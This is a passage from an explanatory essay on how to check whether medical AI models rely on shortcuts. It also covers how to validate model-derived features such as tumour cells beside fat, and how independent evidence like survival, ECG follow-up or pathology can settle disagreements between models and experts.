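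In *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) sorted 20,030 Emory patients into three groups by age, grade, pain and other illnesses. Black patients made up 54% of the group with more pain than their grade would suggest, and 29% of the group with the worst visible damage. So the mismatch between grade and pain exists at Emory too, but the study had no model that predicts pain from the images, so we can't tell from it whether the cause lies inside the knee.

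A replication at Emory would also need new grades. The existing ones come from software that was 76% accurate on an earlier dataset, and nobody has checked them systematically on these patients. Inaccurate grades would explain less of the pain, making a pain model look better by comparison.

### Hospital signatures in tumour slides

Pathologists have found the same problem in microscope slides. Laboratories fix, cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, which leaves a recognisable signature in their images. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) drew attention to its effects in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*.

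*Biased data, biased AI* measured how strongly slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a shared collection that many developers use for training or testing, carry the signature of the institution they came from. The study used 8,579 slides from more than 140 institutions. The researchers predicted each slide's institution from the internal features of two networks, neither of which had been trained to recognise hospitals. Features from a network trained on non-medical pictures gave the right institution 70% of the time, and features from a network trained to classify cancers in the same collection did so more than 86% of the time. If institutions contributed different kinds of cancer, the second figure could partly reflect differences between the cancers.

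Shortcuts in slides can also come from the tumour itself. Developers have trained networks to infer molecular markers, such as mutations, from ordinary slides because laboratory tests for them are slower and more expensive. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) showed that these markers often occur together with each other and with features such as tumour grade. A network trained to detect one marker can therefore learn to detect another instead.

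If 80% of high-grade tumours and 20% of low-grade tumours carry a marker, and the two grades are equally common, a network that recognises only the grade will be right about the marker 80% of the time. Testing it on high-grade tumours alone will expose the problem, because the network will give all of them the same answer. Testing it at another hospital won't expose the problem if the marker is also more common in high-grade tumours there.

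Dawood and colleagues found that the accuracy of real models varied substantially with the status of other markers. They also report that, for several markers, the models did only modestly better than a pathologist could by inferring marker status from features such as grade. According to Pathology in Practice, the researchers want developers to test models within subgroups and compare them with simple clinical baselines.

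*Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a review of 110 studies, concludes that slides do contain molecular information. The most convincing case is microsatellite instability, a marker of faulty DNA repair. *Role of AI and digital pathology for colorectal immuno-oncology* describes models that detected it in bowel cancer with an AUC of 0.96 on groups of patients from outside the training data. The signatures of the training hospitals are very unlikely to explain that result. The models may still have relied on tissue features that merely accompany the marker, which is acceptable for deciding whom to test first but not for claiming a new sign of the marker itself.

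A model's accuracy can drop at a new hospital even if it isn't using a shortcut, because laboratories test for the same marker in different ways. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* cites a study in which the AI's poor agreement with one laboratory test could have reflected a real biological difference between two tests rather than a failure of the AI.

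### Negative controls, matching and masking

The beer experiment is a *negative control*, in which researchers train a network to predict something the image cannot show. If the network succeeds, the data contain shortcuts that a model could use, though this does not prove that the disease model used them. Failure does not rule out shortcuts in the disease model either, because those may be unrelated to the control target. With the same knee images, a control based on beans gave much weaker evidence of shortcuts than the one based on beer.

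Researchers could run a more informative control by shuffling the pain scores among patients who share a site, year, type of machine and race, then training a second network on the shuffled scores. This network could learn the average pain of each group but nothing about individual knees. If the original network predicted the real scores no better than the second one, those four factors would be enough to explain its success.

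Matching means comparing only patients who are alike in the suspected confounders. Matching on clinical centre, for example, exposes a network that recognises only the centre. However, researchers can match only on what they have recorded, and each extra factor leaves fewer patients to compare. Knee pain allows a particularly close match because the Osteoarthritis Initiative X-rayed both knees together. Race, diet, hospital and X-ray date are the same for both of a person's knees, so a network that can tell which knee hurts more must be using something else. This test could support the claim that the network detects a source of pain in the joint, but it could not show that the same source explains differences in pain between racial groups.

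Masking hides the part of the image that should matter. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks on chest X-rays with a rectangle covering the lungs. The networks still detected pneumonia with an AUC of at least 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60. Networks trained on complete X-rays also did better when tested on everything except the lungs than on the lungs alone.

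Fluid around the lungs can remain visible outside a mask, so it is not always suspicious when a model detects it in a masked image. Detecting pneumonia in a masked image is much more suspicious.

Sourget and colleagues found, as one would hope, that networks detected glaucoma in eye photographs better from the optic disc than from the rest of the image. With the disc hidden, the networks did barely better than chance or worse (AUC 0.58 and 0.44, depending on the shape of the mask). With only the disc visible, the AUC was 0.78. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in only one group, healthy or diseased, the AUC rose to 1.0. The network was sensitive to the apparent size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. Masking can therefore reveal cues outside the relevant anatomy, but it misses a wrong cue inside it.

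Researchers can also change one feature of an image and leave the rest alone. *RoentMod* does this with synthetic changes to chest X-rays, to test whether a model responds to the finding it is supposed to detect. This test is not yet possible for the part of the pain model's signal that known features don't explain, because nobody has identified the feature to add or remove.

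## Finding out what the model sees and teaching it to experts

When researchers manage to identify the feature a model is using, they can check their finding by teaching the feature to people. The people learn it from examples and mark it on new cases without the model's help. The researchers then test whether those marks predict the outcome the model predicted.

This check rules out some common shortcuts. A pathologist who looks through a microscope for a particular arrangement of cells is not responding to the grain a scanner adds to an image. Once the feature is known, reviewers can also look for it in disputed cases instead of relying only on the model's score.

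### Tumour cells beside fat

The best example comes from bowel cancer. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) developed a model on slides from 3,652 patients in Graz, Austria, with stage II or III disease. They trained it to predict death from the cancer without specifying which tissue features mattered. In two further groups of Graz patients, its AUC for predicting death within five years was 0.70 and 0.69. It also separated patients at the same stage by risk. Among stage II patients in the more recent group, five-year survival was 57% for those the model rated high-risk and 86% for those it rated low-risk.

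Features that pathologists already record, such as the tumour's depth and grade, explained only 18% of the variance in the model's risk scores. To explain more of it, Wulczyn and colleagues cut the tumour regions into patches about half a millimetre wide. A second network, which measures how similar two images look, turned each patch into a list of numbers, and an algorithm used those numbers to sort the patches into 200 clusters. The researchers then calculated how much of each patient's tumour belonged to each cluster, and used those amounts to predict the first model's risk score. All 200 clusters explained 73% and 80% of the variance in the two sets of patients, and ten of them alone explained 57% and 61%.

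Three pathologists described what the ten groups showed. One group consisted of out-of-focus regions, mostly of low-grade tumour, so the method can pick out flaws in the image as well as features of the disease. The group with the highest risk scores showed small clumps of abnormal-looking tumour cells beside fat, which the researchers named the *tumour adipose feature*. Its patches had an average score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next highest group and 1.03 for patches showing cancer inside blood or lymph vessels, a known danger sign. The amount of this feature alone predicted death almost as well as the whole model, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68.

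The feature still predicted survival when Wulczyn and colleagues compared only tumours in the same recorded depth category. This comparison matters because much of the fat lies towards the outside of the bowel wall, so a tumour that touches it may simply have grown deep, which staging already records.

They then asked two pathologists and three other people to pick out the feature in 200 patches, half of which contained it. The pathologists were right 87.0% and 90.5% of the time, and the other three did slightly better, at 90.0% to 95.5%. This showed that people could recognise the group, but not that their marks would predict anything, because their answers were scored against the clustering algorithm's own sorting.

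### Two pathologists score it without the model

*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) reports the fuller test, on 258 consecutive patients with stage II or III colon cancer in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists studied example patches from Graz and practised on local cases. They then examined every tumour slide through an ordinary microscope, separately and without knowing the patients' outcomes. They recorded whether the feature was absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread.

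They chose the same one of the four answers in 72% of cases and agreed on whether the feature was widespread in 90%, a kappa of 0.69. For comparison, L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappas of 0.23 to 0.28 for cancer inside vessels on ordinary slides, which pathologists assess routinely. Other pairs may agree less often, since these two had trained together.

The table gives hazard ratios adjusted for stage, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A hazard ratio of 2 means that patients with the feature died at twice the rate of those without it.

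| Amount of the feature | Patients | Death from any cause | Death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 1 | 1 |
| One place | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Several places | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

All of the extra risk was in the widespread group. Within two years, 25 of its 63 patients (40%) had died, compared with 32 of the other 195 (16%).

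The researchers' main planned comparison gave a weaker result because it grouped "several places" with "widespread". The hazard ratio was 1.55 for death from any cause (1.07–2.25) and 1.86 for death from the cancer (0.95–3.62), and the second was not statistically significant. The model had learned to predict death from the cancer, so that outcome is more relevant, but only 36 of the 123 deaths were recorded as due to the cancer. The study is good evidence that pathologists can learn the feature and that a lot of it is a bad sign. The best cut-off still needs testing on new patients.

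### Pathologists had found a narrower version

German pathologists described a very similar feature independently of the model in 2021, the same year as Wulczyn and colleagues. They called it SARIFA ("Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas"). SARIFA requires direct contact between fat and at least one tumour gland or a cluster of about five tumour cells at the tumour's advancing edge, while the model's feature only requires the fat and tumour to be close.

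In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) compared the model's feature with the pathologists' definition. Of 175 published patches with the model's feature, 117 (67%) also met the pathologists' definition, including all 25 of the most typical ones. None of 125 patches without the feature did. In most of the mismatches, a strip of other tissue separated the tumour from the fat. In a few, the apparent tumour cells were actually inflammation or clusters of nerve cells.

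The difference between touching fat and being close to it may matter to patients. Reitsam and colleagues looked at 138 bowel cancers without direct contact between tumour and fat, 45 of which had tumour cells close to fat. Survival was not significantly worse in those 45, which suggests that contact accounts for most of the risk. But with so few patients, they could easily have missed a modest difference. If contact does account for most of the risk, the model's category was useful but too broad, and the pathologists' narrower definition is better.

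Much more evidence now supports the narrower version. A meta-analysis by Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, combined seven groups of patients (5,932 people) and found a hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from the cancer (1.55–2.01). Kappa between readers ranged from 0.77 to 0.92. But every study looked back at old cases, there were too few studies to test for publication bias, and some of the people who developed the feature also wrote the meta-analysis. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues call for prospective studies before doctors use the feature to choose treatment.

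Other models have identified the same tissue. Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, studied a different survival model, built on a network pretrained on tissue images, in more than 4,000 patients from four collections. They compared its risk scores with a list of known features, and pathologists reviewed the 20 highest-scoring and 20 lowest-scoring cancers in each collection. High scores were associated with direct contact between tumour and fat, poorly differentiated cells, and tumour budding, in which small groups of cells break away from the tumour's edge. This supports the fat feature, but comparing scores with a list of known features, unlike clustering, can't reveal a new one.

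Clustering has its own difficulty, because a group of similar-looking patches need not have a single definition. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* reports that the group most strongly linked to lymph node spread showed fat and inflammatory cells with occasional tumour cells. Only 11 of 35 published examples met the definition of SARIFA, the feature from Graz that this description resembles. According to the study, such groups can mix several appearances, so that no precise description fits every patch.

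### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Pathologists could describe the fat feature in words. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach ideas that nobody had named. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations.

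Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. For a given position, they took the continuation that AlphaZero chose and a worse one that it had considered. Let $z_t^{+}$ be the list of the network's activations at step $t$ of the chosen continuation, and $z_t^{-}$ the list at the same step of the worse one. They looked for a list of weights $v$ such that

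$$v\cdot z_t^{+} > v\cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{at every step } t$$

Many lists of weights satisfy this, so they chose the one with the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at zero. If one neuron was consistently more active in the chosen continuation and the others varied at random, most of the weight would go to that neuron. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. To focus on ideas AlphaZero had learned late, they used positions where two versions of it, slightly different in strength, disagreed about the best move.

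This produced many candidate concepts, which the researchers filtered twice. The first filter was teachability. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter was novelty. A concept passed if the patterns of activity in AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than the patterns in grandmasters' games could. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving less than 2% of the original candidates.

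Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied three or four concepts each. They tried about four puzzles per concept, saw AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or an explanation for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
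|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to that same square, and could later give up its queen for two lesser pieces. The grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four on new puzzles for this concept.

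Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Scores went up on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If the teaching had no effect, and rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be rises about 1 time in 18.

The larger doubt is about what the grandmasters learned. Unlike the test on the AI student, the test on the grandmasters had no control, so nobody knows how much they would have improved after studying random AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to that. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

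Matching AlphaZero's move is a reasonable definition of success in chess because AlphaZero is much stronger than people. A medical study can't define success as agreement with the model when the model's correctness is in dispute, so the marks in Monza had to predict deaths as well as agree with the clustering algorithm.

### Features that pass or fail for the wrong reason

A confounder can be very easy to learn. If one clinic prints a letter on its X-rays, anyone could learn to spot it in a minute, and different people could then agree almost perfectly on which new images have it. The presence of the letter might even predict whether a patient drinks beer.

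The fat feature is real tissue, so its possible confounders are medical. Wulczyn and colleagues suggest it may be linked to obesity or inflammatory bowel disease, and they could not fully account for differences in treatment. The pathologists in Monza adjusted for age, sex, stage and several features of the tumour, but not for body weight, and none of the studies in the 2026 meta-analysis lists body weight among its adjustments. If obesity explained the link between the feature and death, the feature would still predict death, but it would not identify a more dangerous kind of tumour. The survival model that Reitsam and colleagues studied in 2026 raises a similar concern, because it put a disproportionate share of the Black patients in a US collection into its high-risk group (p = 0.015, with small numbers in some groups).

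Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected a prediction, are weaker evidence than teaching. A map that highlights the border between tumour and fat would look much the same whether the model was responding to contact with fat, the depth of the tumour or the way one laboratory stains fat, yet a pathologist would find it convincing. Schut and colleagues warn that heatmaps can be impossible to prove wrong and can encourage people to see what they expect.

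If pathologists fail to learn a feature, that is also weak evidence that the feature is false. Suppose the cell nuclei in dangerous tumours are 3% larger on average, while individual nuclei vary by about 20%. No pathologist could see the difference, but a computer that averaged 10,000 nuclei would measure each tumour's mean to within about 0.2% and easily detect the difference. Wulczyn and colleagues' 200 groups did not explain 20% to 27% of the variance in their model's scores, and some of that could come from features of this kind.

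Strong models may rely on many such features. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human chess concepts inside a network that plays at grandmaster level. They identified the concepts with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers but only 50% to 65% from its deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. Schut and colleagues' teachability filter would also have discarded any sound idea that was hard to teach.

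When people can't see a feature, a simple program can sometimes measure it instead. If researchers suspected that a model was using the size of nuclei, they could write software that measured only that and test it at another hospital. Its measurements would serve the same purpose as the pathologists' marks in Monza.

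## Choosing independent evidence to decide who is right

Researchers in Monza tested the fat feature against deaths because the model it came from predicted survival. Most disputes between a model and its experts have no such obvious test. A blood test, a later scan and a patient's response to a drug may support different diagnoses for the same patient, and which should count depends on what makes a diagnosis correct.

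### Three views of a correct diagnosis

Gitau argues that, in one sense, a diagnosis is correct if it conforms to the profession's standard. The argument draws on Ludwik Fleck, who wrote in 1935 that scientific facts arise within "thought collectives", communities that share instruments, standards and ways of thinking. When two haematologists disagree about whether a borderline cell is a plasma cell, neither is simply wrong in this sense, because they are applying slightly different versions of a standard that nobody has fully written down.

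The best argument for this view is that doctors know how myeloma responds to chemotherapy from trials that enrolled patients who met the profession's definition. If a model diagnoses myeloma at 8% abnormal plasma cells instead of 10%, it includes patients whom those trials left out, and doctors can't rely on the trials to predict how treatment will affect those patients. On this view, we settle a dispute by consulting a better panel or reading the written criteria more closely, so a model could never be right when the whole profession disagrees with it. Gitau accepts that professions revise their standards, but conformity to a standard can't explain why a revision is an improvement.

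Others hold that a diagnosis is correct if the patient has the cause or mechanism that defines the disease. A woman with chlamydia is infected whether or not any expert agrees, and knowing the cause of a disease often shows how to treat it. The relevant evidence is then a test for the cause, such as one that detects bacterial DNA, or a record of exposure to it, such as years of work with asbestos. This view works less well for conditions with many causes, such as osteoarthritis.

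A third view is that a diagnosis should be judged by how useful it is for prognosis and treatment. BMJ's *Tarnished gold* describes most diagnoses as shorthand for a group of similar pathologies that lead to similar outcomes. Patients want to know what will happen to them and what can be done about it, and a category that mixes harmless tumours with deadly ones serves them badly, no matter how closely pathologists agree on it. On this view, the later course of the illness or its response to treatment decides who is right.

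The views can conflict over a single patient. A tiny tumour may look like cancer to every pathologist and carry the mutations of cancer, yet never grow. Anyone who wants to replace a reference standard therefore has to say what the standard is for. In *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests* (2026), White, Langendam and colleagues propose this as the first step. They screened 5,396 studies, found only 13 on how to establish a new reference standard, and call for formal guidance.

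### A fair umpire

Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, set out three principles for judging a new test when no perfect standard exists:

- Look at the cases where the old and new tests disagree.
- Settle them with a *fair umpire*, meaning evidence that separates diseased from healthy cases and does not favour either test. It need not be perfect.
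- Accept several kinds of evidence as umpires, including prognosis, response to treatment, exposure to a cause and other test results.

Like discrepant analysis, this method concentrates on disputed cases, but it does not change any labels or produce new estimates of sensitivity or specificity. Its only purpose is to find which of two tests is better, and cases where the tests agree can't affect that. *Comparative accuracy* likewise notes that researchers comparing two tests on the same patients do not always need to verify every result.

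An imperfect umpire can still be fair. Suppose it is positive in a share $d$ of ill patients and a smaller share $h$ of healthy ones. If a share $s$ of a disputed group is really ill, the umpire will be positive in a share

$$r = h + (d-h)\,s$$

of that group. The umpire's errors bring the rates in the two disputed groups closer together, but the group with more illness still has the higher rate. This holds only if $d$ and $h$ are the same in both groups, which is what fairness requires.

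The method can distinguish the perfect model from the noisy copy, even though the two had identical scores against the panel. Both labelled 30 patients ill whom the panel labelled healthy, and 40 healthy whom the panel labelled ill. Suppose that 40% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones are admitted to hospital within two years. The first two rows of the table show the admission rates for these two models, and the other rows show other possible patterns.

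| Model: ill, panel: healthy | Model: healthy, panel: ill | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | The model is right (perfect model) |
| 11% | 34% | The panel is usually right (noisy copy) |
| 25% | 25% | Each is right about half the time, or the patients are borderline |
| 40% | 40% | Each finds ill patients whom the other misses |
| 10% | 10% | Each raises false alarms that the other avoids |

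For the perfect model, the rates correspond to 12 admissions among 30 patients and 4 among 40. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1 time in 100. A rarer outcome, such as death, would require many more disputed cases.

The sizes of the groups also matter. Suppose the model calls 200 patients ill when the panel does not, and 80 of them are ill. The panel calls another 20 ill when the model does not, and none of them are. The model's group will have a higher admission rate (22% against 10%), but the model is right about only 100 of the 220 disputed patients, so it makes more mistakes than the panel. When the groups differ this much in size, researchers also need estimates of $d$ and $h$, for example from patients whose diagnosis is certain.

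### How each kind of evidence can mislead

An independent laboratory test usually gives the quickest answer, and pathologists used molecular tests to re-examine disputed brain tumours. But a test that is independent of both the model and the experts can still be biased towards one of them. Suppose a blood test detects 90% of large tumours and 20% of small ones, and never gives a false positive. If every tumour that only the model finds is real but small, 20% of those patients will test positive. If half the tumours that only the experts find are real, and all of those are large, 45% will test positive. The blood test will appear to support the experts, even though a tumour found only by the model was twice as likely to be real as one found only by the experts.

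The later course of an illness is closer to what patients care about, but doctors change it by acting on the diagnosis. In the hospital example, suppose the panel's diagnosis leads to a treatment so effective that ill patients are admitted no more often than healthy ones. The noisy copy's disputed groups will then have admission rates of 11% and 10%, instead of 11% and 34%. The panel correctly diagnosed about 61 of the 70 patients, but those diagnoses now look like false alarms. Researchers can reduce this problem by using records from a time when no treatment existed, or by choosing an outcome that occurs before treatment starts.

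Outcomes can also come from the same biased process as the labels. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate medical AI, warns that label errors may vary with patients' access to diagnostic procedures, so that a model can look accurate because it reproduces past clinical bias. Suppose 10% of patients in both disputed groups have a hidden disease that only a scan can reveal. If doctors scan 80% of the patients whom the experts called ill and 20% of the others, the records will show the disease in 8% of the first group and 2% of the second. The records will seem to support the experts, even though the disease is equally common in both groups.

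Age can also bias the comparison. Suppose the patients whom only the model classifies as ill are 75 years old on average, and those whom only the experts classify as ill are 60. A larger share of the first group will die, even if nobody in either group has the disease. Matching the groups by age would remove this difference.

*An algorithm for the classification of study designs* separates diagnosis, which concerns a patient's state now, from prognosis, which concerns later outcomes. Even an accurate prediction is therefore not quite a diagnosis. For example, high blood pressure predicts strokes, but having high blood pressure does not mean a person has had a stroke.

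Response to treatment is strong evidence when a drug works against only one disease, but many drugs work against several, and many patients would have recovered anyway. Doctors also rarely treat people they consider healthy, so there is usually no treatment response to observe in patients whom only the model classified as ill. Researchers could run a randomised trial to observe how those patients respond.

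### Heart tracings that were positive too early

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity but does not directly measure how well the heart pumps. For that, doctors use an ultrasound scan to measure the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the main chamber pushes out with each beat. In *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019) used ECGs and scans from 44,959 Mayo Clinic patients to train a network to recognise an ejection fraction of 35% or less from the ECG alone.

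On 52,870 other patients, the network had a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%. Among patients whose scans had not shown a weak heart, those with a positive ECG result later developed one at 4.1 times the rate of those with a negative result (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 5.0). In Mayo Clinic's *Study uses AI to create inexpensive...* (2019), Dr Friedman, one of the researchers, says the network was "presumably" identifying subtle changes that occur before the heart muscle weakens. If so, many of its false positives were early detections.

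Many of the false positives counted as false only because of the cut-off. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* reports that 59% of them had an ejection fraction between 35% and 49%, which is already mildly or moderately reduced. The review also reports that 35% of positive results were correct at the original cut-off and 63.4% were correct when any ejection fraction below 50% counted as reduced, which implies that the share was closer to 44%. By either figure, a large share of these patients had weakened hearts at the time of the ECG.

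Patients with a normal scan are therefore a better test. *Artificial intelligence analysis of the single-lead ECG predicts long-term clinical outcomes* followed 1,007 patients for two years, using a simpler type of ECG. Among those with an ejection fraction of at least 50%, and so not barely above the cut-off, 27.2% of patients with a false-positive result died or had another major cardiac event, compared with 11.9% of those with a negative result.

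Age could still explain part of the difference, since a separate study showed that a network can estimate a patient's age and sex from an ECG (Attia, 2019). Across the whole single-lead study, patients with a positive result had 2.9 times as many events as the others. After adjustment for other characteristics, their rate was 1.93 times as high (1.39 to 2.69), so those characteristics probably accounted for a good part of the raw difference, but not all of it.

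*Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* found an even larger difference in patients with left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical wiring. Weak pumping later appeared in 38% of patients with a false positive result and 8.5% of those with a correct negative result. The study describes this as a long-term risk, but the median follow-up was only 117 days. Some of these hearts may already have been weak, and others may have been so close to the cut-off that a small measurement error on the next scan could change the diagnosis. Doctors may also have repeated the scan sooner in patients who were getting worse.

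The original scan can also help decide who is right, because it shows more than the ejection fraction. Rhee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence–Driven Electrocardiogram Screening for Asymptomatic Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, tested a Korean model on 60,711 pairs of ECGs and scans from routine health checks. The model flagged 377 ECGs, and the scan confirmed an ejection fraction of 40% or less in only 29. Of the 348 false positives, 57 (16.4%) had a completely normal scan. Based on the study's other figures, about 65 had an ejection fraction between 41% and 50%, so most of the rest must have had some other abnormality, such as in heart size, walls or valves. How much this supports the model depends on how common such findings were among the people it did not flag. Their median age was 55, and minor abnormalities are common at that age.

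These follow-up results compare patients who had a positive AI result but a normal scan with patients who had normal results on both tests. They are good evidence that the ECG contains information about heart disease that the ejection fraction misses. They cannot show that the AI is more accurate than the scan, because they leave out patients with a negative ECG result and a weak heart on the scan.

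The two disputed groups also differ greatly in size. In *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, which covered 13,960 patients at four US sites, only 30.5% of those with a positive AI result had a low ejection fraction. The reported rates imply that about 2,100 patients were positive only on the AI and about 170 only on the scan. Even if 40% of the 2,100 had early heart disease, the AI would be wrong about most of them. *Tarnished gold* suggests that a new test may need evaluation as a marker of risk before it becomes part of a diagnosis, and the evidence for the ECG model better supports using it as a risk marker.

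### Polyp judges who saw the same images as the AI

During a colonoscopy, AI software can classify a small polyp from the camera image before the doctor removes it. A pathologist then examines the tissue and makes a diagnosis, which is usually the reference standard. In *Prospective Comparison of Pathology and Computer-Aided Optical Diagnosis for Polyp Characterization*, Huang, Dimbu and colleagues (2025) instead judged both the AI and pathology against three expert endoscopists. The endoscopists reviewed images and videos of polyps up to 5 mm across, and the researchers kept the 226 on which all three were confident and agreed. The AI agreed with the endoscopists on 91.2% of these polyps and pathology on 77.0%, so the researchers put pathology's potential error rate at 23%.

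The same group had compared the experts with pathology in *Diagnostic performance and agreement of auditors* (2025), this time treating pathology as correct. On 229 polyps with confident, unanimous diagnoses, the experts' accuracy was 76.9%. In both analyses, the experts' diagnoses differed from pathology on roughly 52 or 53 polyps, and each difference was counted as an error by whichever side was not the standard.

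Most of these disputes were about adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer. All three experts were confident that 41 polyps were adenomas, but the pathologist had classified them as something else. Huang and colleagues suggest that endoscopists may overdiagnose adenomas for fear of missing one, or that the pathologist may have received or cut the wrong bit of tissue. A panel that looks only at camera images cannot tell which explanation is right, because a harmless polyp that looks like an adenoma will mislead both the panel and the AI.

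The experts did not know the AI's output or the pathologist's diagnosis, which is a strength. But the selection of cases also favoured the AI. Fewer than half of the 487 polyps the experts reviewed had confident, unanimous diagnoses, and these were the polyps that looked clearest on camera, where software that reads camera images should do best. Agreement among the experts across all the polyps was only 0.52 (kappa). A single pathologist had examined the tissue, so even if the 23% figure were correct, it would not apply to pathologists in general.

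An earlier study, *Use of Endoscopic Impression, Artificial Intelligence, and Pathologist Interpretation to Resolve Discrepancies* (Shahidi, Rex and colleagues, 2020), used an AI system to resolve disagreements between an endoscopist and pathologists. It examined 644 tiny growths that an experienced endoscopist had confidently called adenomas. Pathologists disagreed with the endoscopist about 186 of them, and the AI's diagnosis matched the endoscopist's in 168 of those (90.3%). The researchers concluded that pathology should not be the gold standard for growths of 3 mm or less.

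| Pathologist's diagnosis | Growths | AI said adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma | 458 | 89.3% |
| Normal tissue | 99 | 90.9% |
| Hyperplastic polyp (usually harmless) | 85 | 89.4% |

The AI called about 90% of the growths adenomas, whatever the pathologist's diagnosis. Nearly all of them may have been adenomas, and the pathologists' other diagnoses mostly wrong. But the endoscopist had already selected growths that looked like adenomas, and the AI may have been classifying them by that appearance. If so, $d$ and $h$ in the umpire formula would be about equal among these growths, and the AI's diagnoses could not show which explanation was right.

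Lost or badly cut tissue plausibly explains why a pathologist would report normal tissue. It is a poor explanation for the 85 hyperplastic polyps, because the pathologist evidently had a polyp to look at. The two kinds of dispute therefore need separate analysis.

Once the doctor has removed the polyp, no one can watch how it develops. Shahidi and colleagues recommend cutting further sections from the specimen, which would be a fairer test. If an adenoma appeared deeper in the tissue, the first sections had missed it. Finding none would support the pathologist, but less strongly, because the adenoma might never have reached the laboratory.

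### Two lung models that survival could not separate

The rival groups of lung pathologists that Lami and colleagues identified had ten and five members. *Standardized Classification of Lung Adenocarcinoma Subtypes and Improvement of Grading Assessment* (2023) reports results on 133 patients for two AI models, one trained on each group's consensus. Each model sorted the tumours into three grades, and survival differed clearly between the grades for both models (P = 0.0017 and P = 0.0003). These P values test whether each model's grades separate patients by survival at all, so the smaller one does not show that its model is better.

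*Human and AI Collaboration to Embrace Diagnostic Diversity and Redefine Ground Truth*, a Digital Pathology Association conference abstract from October 2025, describes the two models' correlations with survival as similarly strong. It suggests that many cases may have no single correct diagnosis, at least until biologists find more detailed markers. That may be true, but the survival result only weakly supports it, because the kappa of 0.926 between the models means they gave different answers in at most about 7% of cases.

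The training labels help to explain this. Lami and colleagues collected the image patches on which each group had reached a consensus. In the first set of images, both groups had reached their own consensus on 3,529 patches, and their labels matched on 3,312 of those (94%). In the second set, the labels matched on 90%. The models had therefore learned largely the same classification from the labels of supposedly rival groups.

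If the models disagreed about 7% of the 133 patients, only nine or ten cases were disputed, far too few to tell from survival which model was right. *The artificial intelligence-based model ANORAK improves histopathological grading of lung adenocarcinoma* tested a different grading model on 1,372 tumours. At the same rate, a collection of that size would give about 100 disputes between the two models.

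The test probably also left out the tumours most relevant to the disagreement. The two groups had disagreed mainly about whether one tumour was invasive mucinous. Lami and colleagues excluded cases that a pathologist had classified as invasive mucinous from their survival analysis, which left 133 of 142 cases. They planned to test their models on the same collection, so the 133 patients in the later study were probably the same people.

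Including those tumours might not have helped much, because invasive mucinous and micropapillary tumours both have a poor prognosis. Survival could be similar whichever diagnosis was correct. Lami and colleagues note, however, that invasive mucinous tumours have a different genetic signature. A genetic test would therefore be better evidence than survival for deciding which type of tumour a patient has.

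## Brain tumours: a classifier that changed the disease categories

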